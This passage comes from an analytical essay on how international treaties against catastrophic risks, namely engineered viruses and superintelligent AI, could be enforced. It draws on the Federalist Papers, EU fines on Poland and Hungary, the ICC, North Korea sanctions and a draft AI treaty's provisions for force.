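How much this matters depends on how dangerous each programme is. Suppose each country outside the treaty has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe during a decade. The table shows the chance that at least one of them does.

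| Countries outside the treaty | If each has a 2 percent chance | If each has a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 18.3% | 99.9% |
| **5** | 9.6% | 96.9% |
| **1** | 2% | 50% |
| **0** | 0% | 0% |

When each programme is fairly safe, every country that joins reduces the risk by a similar amount, so the climate analogy holds quite well. But if each programme is very dangerous, the first five countries to join barely reduce the risk and the last reduces it most, so the last country can demand a lot in return for joining.

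A country whose programme could cause a global catastrophe would also suffer from it, which can give that country a strong reason to join. Suppose nine of ten countries have joined, the catastrophe would cost each country $100 billion, and staying out saves the tenth $5 billion over a decade. If the tenth country's programme has a 50 percent chance of causing the disaster, it expects to lose $50 billion by continuing, so it gains by stopping even without a penalty. If the chance is 2 percent, it expects to lose only $2 billion and gains by continuing, although it imposes the same expected loss on each of the other nine. A government that believes its programme is safe will therefore tend to continue, even if every other government puts the risk at 50 percent. Penalties would then have to make up for a disagreement about the facts, and shared evidence of the danger might do more good than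 a higher tariff. The calculation also changes if the government expects its programme to bring military supremacy, which could be worth far more than $5 billion.

Nordhaus did not model catastrophic thresholds, but suggests that they would create many possible combinations of effort, which might survive one country leaving but not several countries joining and leaving together. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups usually avoided a simulated catastrophe when they knew exactly how much effort would prevent it, and almost always failed when they were unsure. Nobody knows how many virus experiments or how much computing power the world can safely allow.

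An incomplete treaty can still delay the danger if outsiders are far behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want the ban to cover every country. Bourany's best climate club could work without Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, but a virus treaty without those four would leave everyone exposed to viruses from their laboratories.

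## Enforcement through members' own courts and budgets

Trade penalties fall on a whole country, but a forbidden virus programme is the work of particular people, who pay for the laboratory, run it or sell it equipment. If the treaty's rules applied directly to these people, courts in their own countries could use existing police to fine them, jail them or seize their property. The founders of the United States built their constitution on this idea, and the European Union applies much of it without an army.

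### Hamilton's argument against punishing states

After independence, the thirteen American states formed a confederation whose Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not tax anyone. Congress requested $8 million for 1782 but had received about $1.5 million by the end of 1783. In his *Speech to the New York Ratifying Convention* (1788), Alexander Hamilton, George Washington's former aide, recalled that New York had suffered badly in the war because other states gave it too little help.

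Hamilton argued in *The Federalist Papers*, which he wrote with James Madison and John Jay to defend the proposed constitution, that the confederation's basic mistake was to make laws for states instead of for people. He thought a law without a penalty was only advice, but he did not think a stronger penalty on the states would solve the problem. A court can punish a person by sending an officer, but he thought only an army could punish a state. A union that makes laws for states would therefore have to go to war over each breach or let it pass.

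Hamilton explained in *The Federalist 16* (1787) why war would not work either. Several states would usually fall behind at once, and they would have good reason to unite against whoever came to collect. States could also quietly defeat any measure that needed their legislatures' help, because they had "only not to act, or to act evasively". He concluded that the union "must carry its agency to the persons of the citizens" through ordinary courts. A state government that wanted to obstruct the law would then have to break it openly and need its own judges and citizens to go along.

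Madison came to a similar view at the convention that wrote the US constitution. The first plan before the delegates let the union use force against a disobedient state. On 31 May 1787, Madison said that using force against a state would look "more like a declaration of war, than an infliction of punishment", and the delegates put the clause aside. The finished constitution let Congress tax people directly, provided for federal courts, and required judges in every state to follow federal law even where state law contradicted it.

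States can punish one another by exclusion, so Hamilton's choice between war and nothing is too stark. His own union also used force. In 1794 Washington led about 13,000 militiamen against a revolt over a whiskey tax, and the civil war that followed after eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861 killed more than 600,000 people. The American case supports Hamilton on everyday enforcement, such as collecting customs duties, but it doesn't show that courts can hold a union together when whole states rebel.

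### How European law reaches national courts

The European Union is a better test because its 27 members keep their own armies and police. The Union has some armed border guards, but they take instructions from the country that hosts them.

In 1963 the European Court of Justice first held that people and companies can invoke a sufficiently clear treaty rule in their own national courts, a principle called direct effect. The case began when Dutch customs charged Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, a duty of 8 percent instead of the earlier 3 percent on a glue ingredient imported from West Germany. The European Economic Community's founding treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. The court rejected the Dutch government's argument that a private company could not rely on a promise between states.

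A government could still have escaped its obligations by passing a new law that contradicted the treaty. In 1964 the Court held that European law prevails over national law, even a later statute, a principle lawyers call primacy. The case concerned Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power companies. In 1978 the Court added that every national judge must set aside a conflicting statute without waiting for parliament to repeal it or a constitutional court to strike it down.

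A national judge who is unsure what European law means can ask the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort normally must. The national judge then applies the answer in an ordinary judgment. In 1990, for example, British judges suspended part of an act of Parliament that kept Spanish-owned boats from fishing under the British flag. The British government obeyed, as it would any other order from its own courts, and later compensated the owners.

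Letting people sue in members' own courts gives millions of them a reason to enforce the rules. An importer who wants a refund will sue even if no foreign government would risk a quarrel over it. Court enforcement also avoids much of the second-order free riding that weakens sanctions, in which states leave the punishing to others to protect their own trade, because a judge gives up no trade by ruling against the government.

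But the system works only if judges cooperate. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, though the two sides later settled the dispute. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The Court of Justice has since ruled that the Tribunal no longer qualifies as an independent court, as Jaraczewski and Pech (2026) explain in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*. That ruling gives other judges grounds to ignore the Tribunal, but the Court of Justice can't replace the Tribunal's members.

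### Fines on governments

Some breaches need a case against the government itself. The European Commission, the Union's executive, first sends a formal letter, then a detailed opinion with a deadline, and finally sues in the Court of Justice. Most governments comply before it sues. If the Court finds a breach, it usually imposes no fine at first. In October 2026, for instance, it ruled against Hungary for releasing convicted people-smugglers early. Heute's *Tausende Schlepper freigelassen! EuGH verurteilt Ungarn* notes that financial penalties would follow only if Hungary failed to correct the breach. To seek penalties, the Commission has to bring a second case, in which the Court can order a lump sum, a daily fine or both.

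The EU can collect a fine without the government's help because it already holds money due to that country. The Commission sends payment requests at intervals, and if the government refuses to pay, the Commission deducts the amount from those funds. Euronews (2024) described this procedure when Hungary was fined.

Poland was the first country to lose money this way, after it disobeyed an emergency order. In May 2021, at the Czech Republic's request, the Court of Justice of the European Union told Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, until it had decided the case. Poland kept mining, and in September the Court imposed a fine of €500,000 a day. The two countries settled in February 2022, and Poland argued that this cancelled the debt. *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026) explains that the fine protected the general interest in obeying the law, so the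 Czech government could not cancel it in a settlement. The Commission kept the roughly €68.5 million it had deducted.

This rule would be useful in the virus treaty because, without it, a violator could pay its accuser to drop the complaint and so escape penalties that protect everyone else.

The larger Polish case concerned a disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court, created by the governing Law and Justice party, that could punish judges and lift their immunity. In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber, and from 3 November it fined Poland €1 million a day for refusing. Poland closed the chamber in July 2022, and in April 2023 the Court halved the daily fine because Poland had partly complied. The fine ended that June, when the Court made its final ruling against Poland. The total was €556 million, according to Polskie Radio (2025). Poland later challenged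 the deductions for the period after it closed the chamber, about €320 million, but the Union's General Court upheld them in February 2025, according to Notes from Poland (2025).

Hungary resisted for longer. After the migration crisis of 2015 and 2016, Viktor Orbán's government made it almost impossible to apply for asylum inside the country. The Court ruled against Hungary in December 2020, and in June 2024 it ordered the country to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of delay. In its press release, *Asylum policy* (2024), the Court called Hungary's conduct "an unprecedented and extremely serious infringement". The daily fine was about 60 times the Commission's suggestion of just over €16,000 (Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary*, 2024). Hungary refused to pay, and the Union began deducting the money that September (Arab News' *Hungary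 refuses to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules*, 2024).

Orbán never changed the rules before losing the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar. The fine continued because the obligation belongs to the state, not to a particular government, as Magyar Nemzet's *Migration* (2026) pointed out. By early December 2026 Hungary had lost roughly €1 billion. A deal to end the fine seemed close, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance with the Court's rulings, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

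Magyar wants to keep a strict border policy. Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026) reports that in September he suggested briefly suspending the disputed measures. Even a single day under the new arrangement would formally meet the conditions and end the fine. The next day, Hungary could adopt equally strict rules that complied with EU law. A penalty that ends once a formal test is met encourages this kind of minimal compliance. For a virus laboratory, the test would have to be physical, such as inspectors confirming that the staff had destroyed the samples.

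### Withheld funds

Hungary could afford the daily fine, which totals €365 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the country's output. The Union had far more leverage through the funds it had frozen. When Magyar took office, Hungary could regain €16.4 billion of these if it made the required reforms, according to UNN's *Hungary could receive €4.2 billion from the EU*. That is around 8 percent of a year's output.

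Part of this money fell under a law that lets EU governments suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law put the Union's budget at risk. They decide by qualified majority, so the accused country has no veto. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary, 55 percent of three regional funding programmes, because of corruption and weak controls on public contracts. Some of the money lapsed before Hungary reformed, and by 2026 it could recover only €4.2 billion.

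The Union's older political penalty, suspending a member's vote under Article 7 of its main treaty, is much harder to use because every other government must first agree that the member's breach is serious and persistent. Poland and Hungary promised for years to protect each other from this penalty. The European Parliament opened the procedure against Hungary in 2018, and it was still open in October 2026, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026).

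The new Hungarian government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation to recover the suspended money, and EU governments released the €4.2 billion on 13 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary separately requested up to €10 billion from the Union's pandemic recovery fund, and the Commission found that it had met 126 of 127 conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. About €2.2 billion remained frozen over academic freedom.

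| | Turów mine | Polish disciplinary chamber | Hungarian asylum rules | Hungarian budget controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First order or ruling** | May 2021 | July 2021 | December 2020 | No court ruling needed |
| **Penalty began** | September 2021 | November 2021 | June 2024 | December 2022 |
| **Amount** | €68.5 million | €556 million | About €1 billion so far | €6.3 billion suspended |
| **What the government did** | Kept mining and settled with its neighbour | Closed the chamber after eight months of fines | Refused to change the rules until it lost power | Reformed too little; its successor changed the law |
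| **Position in 2026** | Court confirmed the deduction | General Court had upheld the challenged deductions | Fine still running, deal reportedly close | €4.2 billion released |

Money clearly gave new governments a reason to reform quickly, but its effect on the governments that broke the rules is harder to judge. When Poland closed its disciplinary chamber, it was also waiting for about €35 billion in recovery grants and loans, which were probably a stronger incentive than the fine. In both countries the larger changes came only after voters replaced the government, and nobody knows how many voters changed their vote because of the lost money. A coalition facing a deadly virus could not wait for the next election, and some violators hold no free elections.

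The Union has also been inconsistent. In December 2023 the Commission gave Hungary access to €10.2 billion, citing judicial reforms, one day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision. In Poland, the new government regained access to frozen funds in early 2024, before it had repaired the courts. In June 2026 the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, was still urging Poland to carry out rulings on its judiciary (Dobrzyński 2026, *Rada Europy alarmuje ws. polskiego sądownictwa. Padło wezwanie do władz*). A catastrophic-risk treaty should let inspectors or judges decide when to release money, because an official who can release it at will can also use it to bargain over other matters.

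To enforce rules by withholding money, a world body would also need to distribute funds that members wanted. The United Nations has little to withhold from rich countries, because its regular budget is under $4 billion a year and most of them pay in far more than they get back. The annual deposits that could discourage second-order free riding would also help with this problem, because a court could deduct fines from money the coalition already held.

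### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its judges can convict a president, which goes further than European law, but the Court has no police. Its roughly 125 member states have a duty to arrest suspects on their territory, but they have often refused.

The Court issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010, but he kept visiting member states, including Chad, Kenya and Jordan. When he came to a summit in South Africa in June 2015, a Pretoria court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it considered his arrest, but the government let him fly home from a military airfield. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal later ruled that letting him leave was illegal. Mongolia likewise received Vladimir Putin in September 2024, and Hungary received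 Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025, despite warrants for both.

The International Criminal Court can report such a refusal to its member states or, in some cases, to the Security Council. It can fine people it convicts but not member states, and it pays those states no subsidies it could withhold. The European Union can deduct money from Hungary without Hungary's help, but the Court can't bring a suspect to The Hague unless someone arrests him.

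Governments do make arrests when they have their own reasons. Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day, after his family had fallen out with his successor. The reason can also be money. In June 2001 Serbia handed Slobodan Milošević to a different court, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, one day before a conference at which donors pledged about $1.3 billion in aid. Both men had already lost power. The warrants also restrict travel, which inconveniences a ruler but would not close a laboratory. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, where the government would have come under pressure to arrest him.

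### Licences, prison and seizure

For catastrophic risks, this route would start with licences. The virus treaty would set safety standards, and each member would make it a crime to alter dangerous viruses without a licence based on those standards. Each laboratory would name a head who was personally responsible. If national judges gave the treaty direct effect, a worried employee or neighbour could ask the local court to suspend an unlicensed experiment without waiting for a government to complain. Licensing matters more here than compensation because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic it caused.

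Part of this law already exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make it a crime for people under its authority to break the ban. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 provides for life imprisonment, and it covers company directors who agree to the offence or allow it through neglect. Courts can also convict people who supply a foreign programme. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas in the 1980s. A Dutch court jailed him in 2005, but the gas had killed thousands of people long before then, so his sentence could deter only later suppliers.

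Personal liability can deter people whom a corporate fine would not. Suppose an illegal project would earn a company $1 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that a court will convict the company and fine it $2 billion. The expected fine is $600 million, so the project would still be profitable. The head of the laboratory would get a $1 million bonus and face the same 30 percent chance of ten years in prison. By the same calculation, the job is worth taking only for someone who would accept ten years in prison for about $3.3 million. Most scientists would probably refuse, although a person who expected the project to save the world or win a war might not.

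The same laws could cover the directors of AI companies, whose offices and data centres are mostly in known places. A company could still move to a country with lax rules. Trager's plan to certify countries is meant to discourage such moves.

Courts can also seize assets. Under EU law, a Commission fine on a company is enforceable in every member state, and national authorities check only that the document is genuine. This rule covers companies and individuals but not states. The virus treaty could give its court's orders the same force, so that a judge in any member country could freeze a guilty company's accounts or impound its equipment.

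Governments have more protection, because a country's courts normally can't seize property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, such as embassies, warships and central bank reserves. In 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship for a hedge fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release it. Commercial debts are easier to collect. In July 2026 Poland's air navigation agency learned that someone had seized the flight charges owed to it by Eurocontrol, a European air traffic organisation (Dobrzyński 2026, *Spór Polski z Pfizerem uderza w PAŻP. Eurocontrol zajęło środki należne agencji*). The seizure followed a Belgian judgment in a case the drug company Pfizer had brought against Poland. Members of the virus treaty could agree in advance to waive immunity for certain assets, including money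 that shared organisations collect for them.

### When the government is the violator

All of these measures rely on the police of willing governments. They would work well against a reckless company, a university laboratory or a terrorist group, which most governments want to stop anyway. They are much weaker against a government's own secret programme. In England, for example, prosecutors need the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government, to bring a case under the Biological Weapons Act.

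A government can also replace its judges. The Polish disciplinary chamber worried the European Commission for this reason, since a judge who fears dismissal may stop applying European law against the government. Hamilton expected judges and citizens to resist a state that broke the union's law. That is a reasonable hope where courts are independent and newspapers can report a breach, but a military laboratory can hide its work from both.

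The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and went on to run the largest secret bioweapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, its security police, confiscated the hospital records. A foreign court could have jailed a supplier who travelled abroad or frozen a bank account in London, but inside the country the police were protecting the programme.

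## States that cannot be overpowered

The Soviet government ran its secret bioweapons programme for years because no outside power could enter and close the laboratories. Penalties give a government a reason to stop such a programme, but they can't end it if the government is willing to endure them. A country can live with a few uncaught burglars, but it may not survive one foreign government that releases an engineered virus. Some critics therefore argue that rules on catastrophic risk need a world authority with physical dominance, which is the ability to stop a state by force no matter what it is willing to endure.

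### The case for superior force

The argument goes back to the seventeenth century, when Hobbes described life without government in *Leviathan*. Even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody was safe. If two people made a deal, whoever kept it first would be at the other's mercy, because the "bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition" unless both feared some coercive power. Either could treat the deal as void on any reasonable suspicion.

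Hobbes argued that individuals need a common power over them, but he did not apply this argument to states. He saw that kings faced one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies along their borders, but he thought this caused much less misery than anarchy among individuals, because each king still protected his subjects' work. In his day, no small kingdom could destroy a large one overnight. Today, a laboratory in a poor country could kill millions of people in the strongest country with an engineered virus, so Hobbes's argument would apply to states too.

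Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran his country's arms control agency, raised the problem when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", he warned that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). In the virus case, a government could threaten the members, trade with outsiders, or accept the losses. If it values the laboratory more than anything the members can take away, no sanction will deter it.

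Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that economic measures would work without military ones. If the injured country rearmed only enough to restore the old balance, a cheat would lose nothing by trying, a view Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He preferred a larger build-up that would leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. This would do little for the virus treaty, because a bigger army doesn't protect anyone from a disease.

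In *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, the political theorist Pavel Dufek makes a similar argument about organising a defence against asteroids, which might use lasers or nuclear explosives. Each country would be tempted to free ride, though contributions from perhaps 150 of 200 countries might be enough. Dufek replies that governments keep a rule only while they expect enough others to keep it, so every country that gets away with cheating weakens the rule. Members could also reserve new technology for contributors, but he expects it to spread or be stolen.

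Dufek doubts that countries would cooperate willingly on such powerful weapons unless an impartial authority could enforce the rules. He claims that anyone who wants a lasting planetary defence has to accept a world state, and that it may not be democratic. He takes no position on whether such a state would be desirable.

Free riding is less of a problem for asteroid defence than for a virus ban, which can fail because of a single determined government. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody, so many others can free ride as long as somebody pays. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

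*What if states don't listen?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who work on catastrophic risks have offered almost nothing for dealing with a government that simply refuses to act. Their research, aid and lobbying address governments that don't understand the danger, lack the means to act, or see no benefit in acting. How serious this gap is depends on which government refuses.

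### A poor and isolated state

North Korea is the clearest example of a poor country that defied heavy sanctions.

| Years | What North Korea did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| **1985–1992** | Joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and eventually admitted inspectors | Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium |
| **1993–1994** | Announced that it would leave, then agreed to freeze its plutonium plants | The United States threatened UN sanctions, then promised fuel oil and two power reactors |
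| **2002–2003** | Expelled inspectors, left the treaty and restarted its reactor | The United States, which had accused it of secretly enriching uranium, stopped the fuel oil |
| **2006** | Tested its first nuclear weapon | The Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons and luxury goods |
| **2009–2013** | Carried out two more tests | The Council added cargo inspections and financial restrictions |
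| **2016–2017** | Carried out three more tests and launched missiles that could reach the United States | The Council banned most North Korean exports and limited oil imports |
| **2019** | Offered to close its main nuclear site if the harshest sanctions ended | The United States rejected the offer |
| **2024** | Signed a defence treaty with Russia and sent troops to fight Ukraine | Russia ended the work of the UN's sanctions experts |

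The Security Council imposed its harshest sanctions on North Korea about ten years after the country's first nuclear test. They badly damaged its economy. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86 percent in 2018 and that its economy shrank by 4.1 percent. Yet in 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. The government had already survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, so more hardship was unlikely to frighten it.

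Pressure had worked better before North Korea had a bomb. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decisions during the first crisis. The sanctions were still only a threat, and North Korea received fuel in return for a freeze that kept its plutonium plants shut for eight years. The virus treaty should therefore press a government hardest before the laboratory succeeds, and offer it something for stopping.

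The case also shows how distant countries lose interest. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the non-proliferation treaty cared little about North Korea, and East Asian ones cared little about Iraq. A pandemic virus would threaten everyone, so more countries should be willing to act against it. But China, North Korea's most important trading partner, has often feared a collapse on its border more than a few additional warheads, and a neighbour of the virus laboratory might weigh the risks the same way.

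An army would not have been an easy alternative, because even a poor country without nuclear weapons could make an attack too dangerous. American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but Seoul, a city of about ten million people, was within range of North Korean artillery.

### A great power that threatens back

A great power can also discourage other states from making a rule. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drew up a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a falling limit. The charge would have raised up to $15 billion a year from 2030, according to *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025). Governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 and planned to adopt it that October.

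On 10 October the US State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for the plan. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the possible measures included visa restrictions, commercial penalties, sanctions on officials, and a ban on the country's ships in American ports. A week later, governments voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

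The threats were probably not the only cause. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) describes a split in the European Union, where Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to abstain or vote against the plan. Supporters also feared a narrow victory, because countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could later have overturned the plan in writing.

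The extra year did not produce a decision. After a meeting in spring 2026, the head of the IMO said the talks were "back on track", according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). But the United States was trying to end the plan for good. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* describes a cable in which the State Department opposed the charge and a fund to spend the revenue on cutting emissions.

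The next round of talks ended on 4 December 2026 without agreement. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that the talks will resume in April 2027 and any charge is now unlikely to begin before 2029. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* says that Saudi Arabia has proposed letting shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions instead. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* says that governments may now consider a weaker plan that starts more gradually. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific island country, has threatened to take its case to international courts.

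The United States broke no rule here, since the charge was not yet law. But the case shows how easily a great power can pressure small countries one at a time. Suppose a rule would be worth $500 million to a small country, and its vote has a 2 percent chance of deciding the outcome. Voting for the rule is then worth $10 million on average, so threatening a port ban that would cost the country $50 million is enough to change its vote. If 20 such countries could bind themselves to vote together, and their votes had a 60 percent chance of deciding the outcome, supporting the rule would be worth $300 million to each, more than the ban would cost it. The coalition therefore needs its promises of mutual support in place before it writes penalties.

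Limiting AI is harder, because the countries with the most computing power would have to restrict themselves. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding international limit on AI development. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that July, but its plan set no enforceable limits on training. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Both could also retaliate against a coalition that tried to force them, the United States by withholding chips and China by withholding rare earths.

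### A state that never agreed

A country that has never joined a treaty can say it broke no promise. India refused to sign the nuclear non-proliferation treaty because the treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The main suppliers of nuclear technology responded by coordinating their export controls.

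India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. In 1965 Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, had warned that if India built a bomb, his people would "eat grass or leaves, even go hungry" to get one too. The United States and several other countries imposed sanctions on both, but the United States lifted most of its own in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the United States urged the nuclear exporters to exempt India from their main restriction, and they did. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was a useful partner, so it kept its weapons and regained access to nuclear trade.

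Legally, the virus treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't accepted it, but its members can stop selling that country laboratory equipment without its consent, unless they have promised in another agreement to keep trading. If the members and that country all belong to the World Trade Organization, the members would probably have to rely on the organization's exception for essential security interests.

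The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses this approach. As Roberts notes, it forbids members to sell non-members certain chemicals that have both industrial and military uses. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The ban gave countries with chemical industries a reason to join, but it hasn't brought in North Korea, probably the most worrying of the four.

The UN Security Council can go further, because its orders bind almost every country. In 2004 it required all states, whatever treaties they had signed, to pass laws that stop terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could extend the virus treaty's main rule to every country. But any permanent member could veto it, so this would work only against states that no permanent member protects.

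### Force against members and non-members

The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence allows its members to do more than withhold trade. If there is credible evidence that a country or group is building superintelligence or is about to, Article XII lets any member take action such as sabotaging the project's computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. Scher and colleagues call these Protective Actions, and they can also target countries that never joined the treaty or have left it.

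Except in an emergency, the clause requires members to try sanctions or other peaceful steps, such as an appeal to the Security Council, before attacking. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use it to take territory or change a government. They must publish its purpose, its targets and what would make them stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues think most treaties leave such threats unstated. They prefer to spell them out because a clear threat deters better, especially when a government mistakenly expects superintelligence to serve its interests. Written conditions can also make the threat harder to abuse.

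One gap is that a member can attack before the treaty's Executive Council has judged the evidence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The attacker could well be mistaken. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and Roberts notes that it apparently failed to persuade critics that the factory had made any. A suspected virus laboratory would present the same difficulty.

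The legal dispute is about self-defence. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may require attacking before anyone finishes building superintelligence.

Critics of this reading can answer that training an AI system is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but the traditional test is strict. It comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 for supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that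 will take months and may not produce anything dangerous hardly meets that test.

Other lawyers think whether a threat is imminent should depend partly on whether the defender will get another chance to stop it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government legal adviser, proposed this as one of several factors in 2012. This approach suits superintelligence better, since it may be impossible to stop a system once it exists. It could also justify many attacks, because any government can claim that its last chance is approaching.

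The members of an AI treaty can promise not to punish one another for an attack, but they can't sign away the rights of a country outside it. The UN Charter takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Non-members would therefore know from Article XII what to expect, but the article would not make an attack on them lawful. Security Council authorisation would make it lawful. The United States and China, as the leaders of the coalition, would not veto that authorisation, but Russia, Britain or France still could.

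### The strikes on Iran

Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, military targets and scientists. Nine days later the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-piercing bombs on the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many lawyers rejected this justification, partly because American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

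The attacks wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but experts disagreed about how much time this gained. An early American intelligence assessment obtained by the press estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Either delay would be valuable if diplomats could use it.

The strikes also left inspectors unable to check where Iran's enriched uranium was. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Force had not replaced economic pressure, since the three European governments triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August. In 2026 the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran.

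Something similar had happened in Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi sites for four days because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years, so other governments had to guess what Iraq was doing.

Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2025, and Israel quickly gained control of the air, so these strikes are weak evidence of what would happen if a nuclear power were attacked. They do suggest which programmes are vulnerable to bombing. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and depends on thousands of expensive chips, so bombing could disable it for a long time. A virus sample fits in a freezer, and the government could move it before an attack. If it didn't, bombing the laboratory might release the virus.

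### Whether a world army could do better

Supporters of unarmed enforcement reply that a world army would also fail against a nuclear power. Suppose a nuclear-armed country's virus programme has a 5 percent chance of killing 100 million people, an expected toll of five million. An attack by a world army with a 60 percent chance of ending the programme would save three million lives on average. If the attack also had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 50 million people, it would kill five million on average. The attack would do more harm than good unless the chance of nuclear war were below 6 percent.

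If the programme instead had a 50 percent chance of killing 100 million people, the same attack would save 30 million lives on average and be worthwhile even at quite a high risk of war. This is why people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone are more willing to consider force. But the target government would find the threat reasonable only if it shared their estimate, and then it would probably have stopped the programme already.

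Clark and Sohn's plan to disarm every country first would avoid this problem, but it relies on the great powers' consent, and the objection is that their consent is not enough. A government could also hide a few nuclear weapons, which would be more valuable once everyone else had destroyed theirs. The UN Peace Force would then face the same stand-off it was supposed to end.

Hobbes and Dufek could both answer that this only shows how dangerous the world is without a common power. But it also means that critics of unarmed enforcement have to explain not only its failures but how the world could create an army strong enough to do better without causing a war in the process.

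### Slowing a programme down

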